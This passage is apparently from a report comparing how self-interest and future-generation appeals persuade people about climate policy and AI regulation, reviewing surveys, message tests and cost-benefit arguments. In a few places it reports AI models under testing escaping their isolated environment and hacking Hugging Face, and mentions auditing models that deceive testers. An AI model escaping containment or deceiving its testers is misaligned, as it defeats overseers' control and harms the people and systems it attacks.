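The Common Cause Foundation has a broader objection to self-interest appeals, which concerns their effect on people's values. Crompton argues that concern about climate change, support for ambitious policy and willingness to demonstrate or lobby all depend on what people consider important in life. Communication can strengthen some values at the expense of others. On this view, appeals to self-interest could win a vote on insulation grants but leave people less willing to pay for anything that mainly benefits others.

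He illustrates this with Britain's National Health Service. People see a deduction on their payslips every month, and when they are ill they see a doctor without paying. He says this repeated experience makes it seem normal for everyone to share the cost of a public good, and probably makes people more willing to share the cost of a safe climate too.

One objection is that a leaflet influences people's values much less than a health service does. Values form over years, and few people will become more selfish because they read a paragraph about their energy bills. Crompton largely accepts this in his response to the journalist David Roberts, who had cited Bernauer and McGrath's null result as evidence that campaigners worry too much about framing. Crompton agrees that everyday life rapidly "washed out" the effects of climate messages, because people encounter far more advertising, celebrity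 gossip and news about share prices. He concludes that campaigners should work with groups in other fields to change how people talk about public goods in general.

This concession weakens the case against using self-interest in any particular campaign. If a message about future generations is too small to strengthen public-spirited values, one about cheaper heating is presumably too small to weaken them. The argument still has some force against a whole movement that relies on self-interest for decades, or against policies presented as a bargain. Fifteen-minute experiments can't test such long-term effects, and there is little direct evidence for either Crompton's prediction or the reply to it.

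The Canadian rebate gives his view some slight support. It led people to ask whether they got back as much as they paid, which is the question he fears people will ask about the health service. Many thought they did not, although most of them did. A tax defended mainly on the grounds that it leaves people better off becomes hard to defend once they stop believing it.

### A health message that raised concern but discouraged action

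A self-interest appeal can also persuade people but make them less willing to act. Levine and Kline, in *When Does Self-Interest Motivate Political Engagement?*, argue that this happens when a message reminds people of a hardship they already have. Political activity takes time, money and energy. Someone caring for a sick parent may readily agree that climate change threatens people's health, but the thought also reminds her how little energy she has to spare.

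They first tested this with a national environmental organisation. In May 2016 they emailed 100,708 women over 30 from a petition website's list, choosing this group because it responds most often. These women are also likely to have health problems or to look after someone who does. Everyone received a message in favour of clean energy policies with a link to a petition. A third of the messages also said that climate change harms health, and another third said that clean energy improves health.

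| Message | Signed the petition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of health | 321 | 0.96% |
| Harm to health | 269 | 0.80% |
| Benefits for health | 366 | 1.09% |

The warning about harm significantly reduced the number of signatures. The message about benefits clearly did better than the warning and seemed to increase signatures, though the increase was not quite significant.

The researchers couldn't tell from the emails whether health problems were the reason, because they didn't know who had them. So they surveyed 526 people on Mechanical Turk that November. About 41 percent reported that they or a family member had had a health emergency in the past year. The researchers measured whether people agreed to join the mailing list of 350.org, a climate campaign group.

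| Message | Joined: recent health emergency | Joined: no health emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of health | 34.9% | 18.8% |
| Harm to health | 18.2% | 25.2% |
| Benefits for health | 36.8% | 32.3% |

Among people with a recent health emergency, the warning roughly halved the number who joined. Yet it seemed to make them more concerned about climate change, by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, though this increase was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Among everyone else, the warning did not reduce sign-ups. In the two groups combined, sign-ups would have fallen only from about 25 to 22 percent, so researchers who hadn't asked about health emergencies would have missed the effect.

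Among people with a recent emergency, the warning did not make them more anxious or less hopeful than the control message did. This counts against the possibility that the warning discouraged people simply because it was gloomier than the message about benefits.

Strangely, people in the control group who had a recent emergency were nearly twice as likely to join as those who had not. Levine and Kline have no firm explanation. Each group with an emergency had only about 70 people, so the control group may have included unusually keen activists by chance, which would make the drop look larger than it was. The much bigger email experiment found an effect in the same direction, so the warning probably did discourage some people, though the evidence for why it did is weaker.

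The finding matters more for recruiting activists than for winning a referendum, because voting takes little energy and most people's opinions may matter more there than their stamina. It also gives co-benefits some support, which they lacked in the megastudy. The message that clean energy improves health describes a co-benefit, and it did at least as well in both experiments as the message without one. A campaign seeking signatures from tired people might do better to talk about cleaner air than about disease.

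### When opponents talk about the cost

Outside an experiment, opponents of a fuel tax will talk about the price, and the conjoint study of climate agreements suggests that this argument is effective.

In the model, a speech about clean air raises the listener's k from 40 to 60 and her total from 90 to 110, so she accepts a tax that she thinks will cost her 100. If an opponent then persuades her that it will cost 115, she refuses again. She still values clean air more than she did before the speech, so researchers who surveyed her only about clean air would conclude that the speech had worked. The opponent could also try to lower p by telling her that other countries will go on polluting, though that would not weaken the argument about clean air.

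Fesenfeld and colleagues expect framing effects to be much weaker when arguments for and against a measure cancel each other out, citing a 2013 study by Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen of frames and counter-frames on clean energy. They acknowledge that survey experiments, including their own, seldom include counterarguments. Potential Energy's test included one, a warning about higher bills, but it can't show how much the warning reduced support.

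The Canadian rebate experiment took place a few weeks after a federal election in which carbon pricing had been a prominent issue. Conservative supporters were more likely than Liberals to remember negative advertisements about it and to say that these had made them less supportive. Telling people about their rebate did not increase support for the tax. The Swiss experiment took place in a quieter period, and the same kind of information modestly increased support for the existing scheme. Many other things differ between the two countries, so this comparison is only suggestive. But in June 2021, after opponents had campaigned heavily on costs, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised both the tax and the rebate.

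A proper test would randomise the opponents' reply as well as the message. Some people would read about clean air, some would read that the tax adds £10 a month to their fuel bill, some would read both, and some neither. If the clean-air message raised support by 4 points on its own but by only 1 point with the reply, the reply would have removed most of its effect. Two more groups, one reading a speech about 2100 and the other reading the speech and the reply, would show which appeal keeps more of its effect when opponents respond. Asking everyone again a month later would also help, because people may remember the £10 for longer than the argument for the tax.

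## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on AI messages than on climate messages, and most of those described here date from 2025 or 2026. The self-interest appeals are mostly warnings about jobs or children, rather than promises of a co-benefit like the cleaner air in climate messages. The appeals to humanity's future are mostly warnings of extinction, which would also kill the listener. Someone who ignores such a warning may care a great deal about future generations but not believe that AI threatens them.

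Suppose the minister now proposes compulsory safety tests for advanced AI systems. The tests would delay useful products and make them more expensive. She could defend the tests by talking about listeners' jobs, their children or human survival.

### Headlines about catastrophe and present harms

Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions about individuals. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. The participants lived in the United States and the United Kingdom (University of Zurich, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*). Some saw headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about present problems, such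 as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's potential benefits.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, even after reading about threats to humanity. Such high initial concern could hide an increase but not a decrease, so the finding that the headlines did not distract people from present harms is fairly convincing, at least for people who read a few headlines once.

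This evidence doesn't settle whether talk of extinction distracts institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, notes that such talk could still affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. People can worry about both bias and extinction, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to divide that time between them.

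The greater difficulty for the minister is that people can be concerned about a risk without supporting a costly rule to reduce it, as the 20-country survey's video on climate impacts showed. Hoes and Gilardi's result removes one objection to talking about extinction, but it doesn't show that such talk increases support for any measure.

### Jobs, children and extinction in a MaxDiff test

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for appeals to self-interest. In October 2025, the study asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked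 the most and least compelling in each set.

Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, while respondents were more likely to pick the other three themes as least persuasive. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. Its best result was fourth place, among people aged 18 to 24.

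Each respondent saw 60 messages, so each of the 18 came up about three times per person. That is plenty of data for ranking the 18 messages, but it is much less informative about the six themes, because each theme had only three wordings. Respondents disliked one mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", so much that it pulled down the whole theme. The other two mental health messages averaged zero, meaning that people picked them as best about as often as worst. Three different messages about extinction might also have done better or worse than the ones tested.

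Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". But MaxDiff scores are relative, and without a control group they can't show whether the extinction messages persuaded people a little, not at all, or in the wrong direction. The test also didn't ask about support for any policy. A person worried about her job might sign a petition for retraining grants, and one worried about extinction might sign a petition for safety tests, but both would count as "action" in this test.

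The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, organisations that run or advise campaigns. They say that warnings of mortal danger were what moved them to act, so the ranking goes against their own experience. But they use it to support a strategy they recommend in the rest of the paper, which is a reason to repeat the study independently.

### Whether self-interest explains the ranking

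Some details of the result don't fit the conclusion that self-interest persuades people more, even though jobs and children are more personal concerns than the survival of the species.

People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children. Most people that age have retired or soon will, so they have less to lose from automation than a 30-year-old. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people of grandparents' age are especially worried about AI's social consequences. Either family loyalty or concern for the young in general could explain this. Respondents without children also ranked the messages about children second, which neither self-interest nor loyalty to their own offspring easily explains.

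Participants in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Political scientists gave this habit of separating private life from public affairs as one reason why self-interest only weakly influences policy opinion. So even if the minister convinces a listener that her job is at risk, the listener may sign up for an evening course instead of supporting the safety tests.

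In a separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, the Seismic Foundation looked for groups that were worried about AI and inclined to take civic action. It recommends two of them as audiences. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" fit the self-interest account, since they worry most about their own jobs and finances. The "World Guardians" feel that their jobs are relatively safe but are almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. The researchers estimate that the World Guardians are also the larger group, with 31 million people against 20 million.

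An experiment in Britain supports the same conclusion. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age adults use generative AI. Using it did not make them feel more at risk, and it improved their opinion of the technology, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. Fear for their own jobs apparently did not cause this change.

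### A British trial with a real petition

In March 2026 the research organisation Social Change Lab ran a trial that comes closer to measuring persuasion. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as a preregistered experiment in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. The researchers then measured participants' willingness to act, and over a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation.

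| Harm | Score on the index of willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environment | 100 |
| Jobs | 58 |
| Relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Messages about extinction again did worst, this time in a randomised trial in another country. Their low rank in the American test is therefore less likely to be due to the wording of the three sentences used there. However, messages about jobs did much worse than messages about the environment, which was not among the six themes in the American test.

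The scores come from an index that gives the top scorer 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers were willing to act, and small differences can look large. Social Change Lab planned eight groups per country in its funding proposal for the research, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the trial kept to that number, each group had about 430 people, and the difference in signing rates between two groups would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The gap between first and last place may therefore be reliable even if the order in the middle is not.

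It is also unclear which appeal the environmental text represents. Data centres can raise the electricity bills of people who live nearby, which concerns self-interest, but they also add to emissions that affect everyone. The post argues that people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and "fightable". Whether a harm is fightable is a matter of efficacy. Residents can stop a data centre by winning over one planning committee, whereas few people know what would stop a superintelligent machine. In the model, the extinction text may have lost because p was low, even among readers who thought a great deal was at stake.

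### Fear, hope and support for regulation

An early experiment suggested that efficacy matters. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, either through human misuse or by escaping human control. One focused on the danger, one was more hopeful and described promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

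The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9 percent rated existential risk from AI as extremely high on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not significant. Readers of the hopeful article thought regulation was more likely to work and found the article more credible, and these two judgments statistically accounted for at least part of its effect on support.

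Support for a more drastic measure, a six-month pause in some AI development, was highest after the frightening article. The question included a summary of different opinions on a pause, so participants had some idea of the case against it. This result may be because people accept a modest rule if they think it will work, but accept giving up progress only if they are alarmed. The experiment can't confirm this because it used only one article for each emotion, and Roniger acknowledges that the articles differed in more than emotion. She also tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely.

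Even so, the study had a control group and asked about policy, unlike the MaxDiff test. It found that messages about catastrophe can increase support for regulation. This is compatible with those messages coming last in the later rankings.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested the environmental argument in a similar way in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a survey of 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI saves energy and speeds up the move away from fossil fuels, others read that its energy use rivals that of whole nations, and a control group read nothing. Attributing the text to a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference. The table gives the effects compared with the control group, on scales from −100 to 100.

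| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |

The negative text changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. The effect on regulation was significant in a one-sided test, which Brodeur and colleagues had registered in advance because they expected an increase, but it would have narrowly missed significance in the more common two-sided test.

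The positive text had a much larger effect on support for subsidies than the negative text. It described how AI saves energy in buildings, which is what the subsidized technology does, whereas the negative text was about AI in general. Similarly, in the 20-country survey, the video about climate policies increased support only for the measures it explained and closely related ones. The minister would probably persuade more people by explaining how safety tests catch dangerous systems than by describing the dangers of AI.

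Participants in this experiment had no reason to expect that regulation would cost them money, since it would fall on AI companies. The experiment's 5-point result is therefore a poor guide to how many people would accept higher prices or slower progress.

*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered trial, applies a similar design to the argument about jobs. It randomly assigns people to videos that include one on how technology can replace workers and an unrelated one on an economic theorem, then measures their policy preferences. The results could show whether the theme that people prefer in a MaxDiff test also changes what they want governments to do.

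### Fear of death or disbelief

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. The first, from terror management theory, is that reminders of death make people so anxious that they defend themselves by dismissing the message and holding on to their existing beliefs. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth and so find forecasts of rapid progress unrealistic. The third is that people struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for applying these ideas to AI.

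Its own results count against fear of death as the main explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction, and did best among the oldest respondents and Trump voters. When focus groups discussed children, they repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. If thoughts of death put people off, the theme of children should also have done worse.

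Roniger's experiment is also hard to reconcile with a defensive reaction. Among people who read the frightening article, the share who rated the risk as extremely low was a third of that in the control group. If readers had dismissed the article to protect themselves, that share should have been higher. Readers found the article less believable than the hopeful version, which limited its effect.

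Disbelief is a simpler explanation. In a June 2026 poll of 3,008 American voters, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). For most of the others, a speech about extinction is about something they don't expect to happen.

But the same poll shows that expecting extinction isn't enough to make voters prioritize AI. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not name AI. That leaves about 2 percent who did both. So about 7 percent of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, against 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. The figures are rounded, but the difference is clearly small.

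It may be too harsh to say these voters "don't care", since they could be worried about AI but more worried about rent. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why people rejected a statement that made extinction risk from AI a global priority. The most common reason, mentioned by 36 percent of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. Fear of death could still explain why some people who believe in the risk avoid thinking about it, but it isn't needed to explain why people with bills to pay put other issues first.

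An incident in July 2026 provided a rough test of disbelief. OpenAI models undergoing tests escaped from their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research firm Engagious happened to be running focus groups on AI messages at the time, with separate groups of liberal and conservative men and women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to show how they felt about what they heard. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) compares a round of these tests in late July with one in mid-August.

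In the first round, the script argued that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because the heads of AI companies did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the argument with an account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed future catastrophes as scaremongering.

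If participants had been avoiding thoughts of death, a more believable danger should have made them more defensive, but it made them more receptive. The evidence is still weak because the groups were small, there was no control, and the second script also differed in other ways, such as including an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction.

In the first round, participants supported all six policies in the script, including compulsory risk tests and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Their doubts were often about whether the policies would work. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or governments to enforce them badly, and some conservative men asked what would constrain China if America held back. A more frightening speech about extinction would not address either objection.

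### Before-and-after studies

Other studies ask the same people for their views before and after they read or hear a message. Without a control group, it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from the message and how much from people guessing what the researchers hope to find.

*Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot experiment in which participants spent about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. Afterward, 79 percent said they had become more concerned, and 80 percent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. The problem with these self-reports is that asking people directly whether a text has changed their minds encourages them to say yes. People who already held the view can also be counted as persuaded.

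In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked for opinions in separate surveys before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

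Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 51 to 57 percent. People new to the subject changed their estimates most.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
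| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This fits Bernauer and McGrath's suggestion that arguments have little effect on people who have already heard them. If so, arguments about AI should still have more potential to persuade than arguments about the climate. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. Attendees who were surprised by the talk might have concluded that they had known very little before, which would produce the same pattern.

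The audience was also far from typical, since people had chosen to attend a talk about a book that predicts everyone's death. Before the talk, their median estimate of the risk was about 50 percent, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. And 93 percent already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent in a 2023 national poll. After the talk, 96 percent agreed, and more people agreed strongly. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the attendees were self-selected and may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Their survey suggests that an hour of discussion can strengthen the views of an interested audience, but it provides little evidence about voters who would never have come, and it included no question about a particular law.

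*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects people's views, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change opinions at all, the researchers also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks. These readers came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. Warnings like these might therefore make people doubt that the minister's safety tests would work.

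In the model, a speech built on such material might raise s, o and b but lower p for the measure it is meant to promote. A listener who concludes that nobody can control these machines has little reason to pay for tests. The evidence is only suggestive, because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading and came in a fixed order, which could explain some of the change. The result about society is more reliable because that question was the same both times. Hou and colleagues did not ask about support for policies.

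### Rules that come with a price

Some surveys from 2026 do mention the drawbacks of AI rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that American voters consistently chose rules over keeping the country's lead in AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) paired each option with the strongest objection to it in most of its policy questions, and found that support for oversight held up across several ways of asking. The institute campaigns for such oversight, so its choice of objections deserves some scrutiny.

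These polls show how many people accept a trade-off, but not which argument would persuade the rest. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found, in a seven-country conjoint experiment, that the preference for safety over innovation was stronger among people who expected AI to affect them personally. This offers some support for appeals to self-interest, but the experiment did not randomise this expectation, and people who hold it may differ in other ways.

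The costs in these surveys are also remote from most households. Falling behind China or having less innovation would be a loss to the nation, but few voters would notice it in their own budgets. The minister's safety tests might add £5 a month to the price of an AI assistant that a listener uses every day. To find out which appeal still persuades people to accept the tests at that price, researchers would have to state the £5 in the question and randomly assign people to hear about jobs, children, extinction or nothing before they answer.

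## Whether the climate findings carry over to AI regulation

Until somebody runs that experiment, the minister has to extrapolate from the much larger body of research on climate messages. Climate policy has side benefits for the people who pay for it, most of the harm it prevents is years away, and voters notice what it costs them. Rules for advanced AI differ in all three respects, so the arguments that worked for a fuel tax may not work for her safety tests. The differences also don't all favour the same appeal.

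### Which present harms each rule would reduce

Coal plants emit both soot and carbon dioxide, so someone who wants one closed only because of her asthma also helps the climate. The harms of AI aren't linked in this way. A company could stop its chatbot from discussing suicide with teenagers and go on training more powerful models as fast as before. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so a rule about products released to the public might not have covered them.

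The size of the co-benefit depends on the rule. The table compares typical versions of four proposals, including a pause in training the most capable ("frontier") models. A particular bill could do more or less than the typical version.

| Measure | Present harms it could reduce | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety rules for chatbots | Self-harm, sexual content and emotional dependence among young users | Small, unless the rules also cover how companies train and test models |
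| Compulsory incident reporting | Repeats of known frauds, hacks and faulty decisions | Moderate, since near misses expose dangerous behaviour, but only after it has happened |
| Independent audits | Biased hiring, privacy breaches and weak security, if auditors look for them | Possibly large, if auditors test for dangerous abilities before release |
| Pause in frontier training | Few, though it might slow future job losses and the building of data centres | Possibly large while it lasts, if other countries join |

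This makes it harder to win support for rules on catastrophic risk by advertising their side benefits. Child-safety rules have the most obvious benefit today but probably do the least to prevent catastrophe. A pause might do the most, but it would not change the chatbots and hiring software already in use.

Reporting and audits offer more overlap. One reporting system could record both a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to hurt himself and an agent that broke out of its test environment, and engineers might find that the two failures had similar causes. For audits, the overlap depends on what is checked. An audit of hiring software checks whether it rejects women more often than equally qualified men, while an audit of a frontier model would check whether it can help someone build a weapon or deceive its testers, so a voter who wants the first won't necessarily agree to pay for the second.

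An older survey shows that rules with present benefits can be popular. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the opinions of about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and another 500 in 2023. Majorities thought the country would benefit from stricter data privacy rules (80 percent), retraining (76 percent), rules to keep deployed AI systems safe, robust and fair (72 percent) and audits of hiring systems for bias (52 percent). The safety rules in the survey covered only deployed systems, not models that companies are still training.

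Democrats and Republicans in this survey expected similar harm from AI in most areas but disagreed much more about what to do. So the gap between concern and support for policies found throughout the climate research appears here too. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. That is a much bigger shift than most messages achieve, although Hatz and colleagues can't rule out causes other than ChatGPT's release.

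### Whether survival counts as self-interest

A fuel tax protects people in 2100, most of whom the listener will never meet, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI might happen within years and kill the listener. For people who believe this, an appeal to humanity's survival is also an appeal to self-interest, so the contrast between the two appeals partly disappears.

In the model of the listener, a rule of this kind would have a small co-benefit and a large personal stake. Suppose k is 10 instead of 40, s is 60 instead of 10, and everything else is the same as for the fuel tax. The total is then 0.5 × (60 + 40 + 50) + 10 = 85, which is less than the cost of 100, so she refuses.

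| Change from the starting point | Total | Support? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | No |
| Perceived chance p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | 115 | Yes |
| Co-benefit k rises from 10 to 30 | 105 | Yes |
| She gives future people no weight | 60 | No |
| She gives nobody else any weight | 40 | No |

These numbers are also arbitrary, but the structure is informative. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 30 to the total here but would add only 20 for the fuel tax, because more of the AI rule's benefit depends on whether it works. Concern for others still matters. A listener who cared about nobody else would refuse even if she was certain the rule would work, since 60 + 10 is less than 100.

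The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known case for treating survival as a personal matter. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (Alexander, 2022), he recommended that advocates who talk to non-philosophers say little about longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority of our time. A listener under about 50 could die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone she knows. She can see why that is bad without first deciding whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as she does. Any objections would then be about how likely the catastrophe is, which Alexander considered the right thing to argue about. He also thought that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons would rarely disagree in practice. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* similarly argues that curbing existential risk seems important "even without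 big philosophy ideas".

The philosopher William MacAskill disagreed in a comment on Alexander's post. He cited message tests by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in which the three most effective messages were about preparing for pandemics and other threats, the odds that one's children or grandchildren will face a disaster, and a good future for "the children of their children". People responded better to the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" than to "existential risk". When people rated how much the government should prepare for about ten dangers, AI came last.

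Another commenter pointed out that two of the three winning messages are mainly about risk, which supports Alexander at least as much as MacAskill. The tests were also run before ChatGPT, when few people had reason to think about dangerous AI, so AI's low rank is out of date. The message about grandchildren is as ambiguous as the climate version, since family loyalty could explain its success.

Another reply is that warning people they might die persuades them only if the chance is fairly high. If AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction over the next thirty years, someone who cares about all later generations could still make preventing it her first priority, but someone who cares about her own survival would have more reason to fear heart disease. Alexander's approach therefore depends on listeners accepting a high estimate of a danger that has never occurred, and a speaker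 can't easily justify one in a few minutes.

Self-interest can also favour faster development. MacAskill worried that people who learn how much AI could do for them, and who think the danger is small, will want companies to hurry. Suppose a ten-year pause would reduce a patient's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point, but the delay to new drugs would raise her chance of dying of her illness by 5 points. If survival is all she cares about, she should oppose the pause. This argument would find a receptive audience. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026, Americans think AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs.

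An appeal to the interests of later generations doesn't have this weakness, because the drugs would still arrive, only later. The patient might reject that appeal too, but she would have to put her own interests before theirs.

### What safety is worth to people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue from self-interest, applying the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use. They draw on published estimates to put an American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next ten years at about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

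They propose a package that includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and assume that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. To value the lives saved, they use the amount Americans are willing to pay for small reductions in their risk of death. For example, if each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average.

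| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Chance that such a catastrophe kills any given American | At least 5 in 9 |
| American lives saved, on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |

The benefit exceeds the cost. The package costs about $1,200 per person across 330 million people, or $10 a month for ten years, and its benefit is worth about $1,960 per person. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone exceeds the cost. Several of the assumptions behind these figures are deliberately cautious. With a larger cut in risk (0.5 points), a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

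The 0.1-point estimate is the least well supported number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the evidence about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what the number means but provides no evidence for it. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so a fairly small overestimate would change the conclusion.

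The result also depends on the country. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and its government values a statistical life at roughly £2 million. With the other cautious assumptions unchanged, the same reduction in risk would be worth only about $50 billion to Britain. A British minister could not justify paying for the whole package on these grounds, but might justify paying a share if other countries joined.

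A bigger problem for AI regulation is that most of the package's money goes to preventing pandemics. At most $10 billion goes to AI, for research on safety and governance. The calculation doesn't include what people lose when a rule delays products or cures. Shulman and Thornley themselves say that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of life-extending treatments. Their argument therefore strongly supports cheap measures, probably including incident reporting, but it leaves open whether a long pause would do people alive today more good than harm.

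They also explain why they don't base their case on the interests of future generations. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for trillions of people never to exist, almost any sacrifice today would be worthwhile for a tiny reduction in risk, and a democratic government that acted on this premise would soon lose its voters' support. This objection applies to an unlimited duty to the future, but not to the view that future people matter a great deal and governments may demand only so much from the living. Most voters who respond to an appeal about their grandchildren probably hold some such view.

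Shulman and Thornley still see a role for appeals to humanity's future. Some projects do little for people alive today, such as refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should fund these projects to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral conviction, and that advocates can try to increase that willingness. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually. On this view, advocates can appeal to listeners' own lives when arguing for safety tests, but the case for refuges has to rest on what we owe to those who come later.

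Even a sound calculation may persuade nobody, because few people will follow an argument about discount rates and everyone benefits from a safer world whether or not they campaign for it. Shulman and Thornley think calls for these measures are "unlikely to win much public favor" at first, because people know so little about the risks. They hope that committed advocates can change this by making the danger more vivid. The climate experiments give only modest grounds for that hope, since vivid descriptions of danger raised concern more reliably than they raised support for policies.

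### Whether voters see a price

Price had a large effect on support for climate agreements, but the cost of AI rules to a household is much less clear. If safety tests delayed a new AI model by four months, most people would never know what they had missed.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a conjoint experiment run in seven countries in December 2025, asked people to compare proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal's stated purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", and respondents chose the safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often. The proposals also varied in whether governments or companies wrote the rules and whether the rules were national or international, but these features had about a quarter as much effect.

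The 12 points understate the preference. In about 43 percent of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so the respondent couldn't choose between safety and innovation. The last column of the table gives the approximate share who picked safety when the purposes differed.

| Country | Advantage of safety | Share who chose safety when the purposes differed |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 points | 70% |
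| Germany | 21 points | 68% |
| United States | 17 points | 65% |
| South Africa | 14 points | 62% |
| Brazil | 9 points | 58% |
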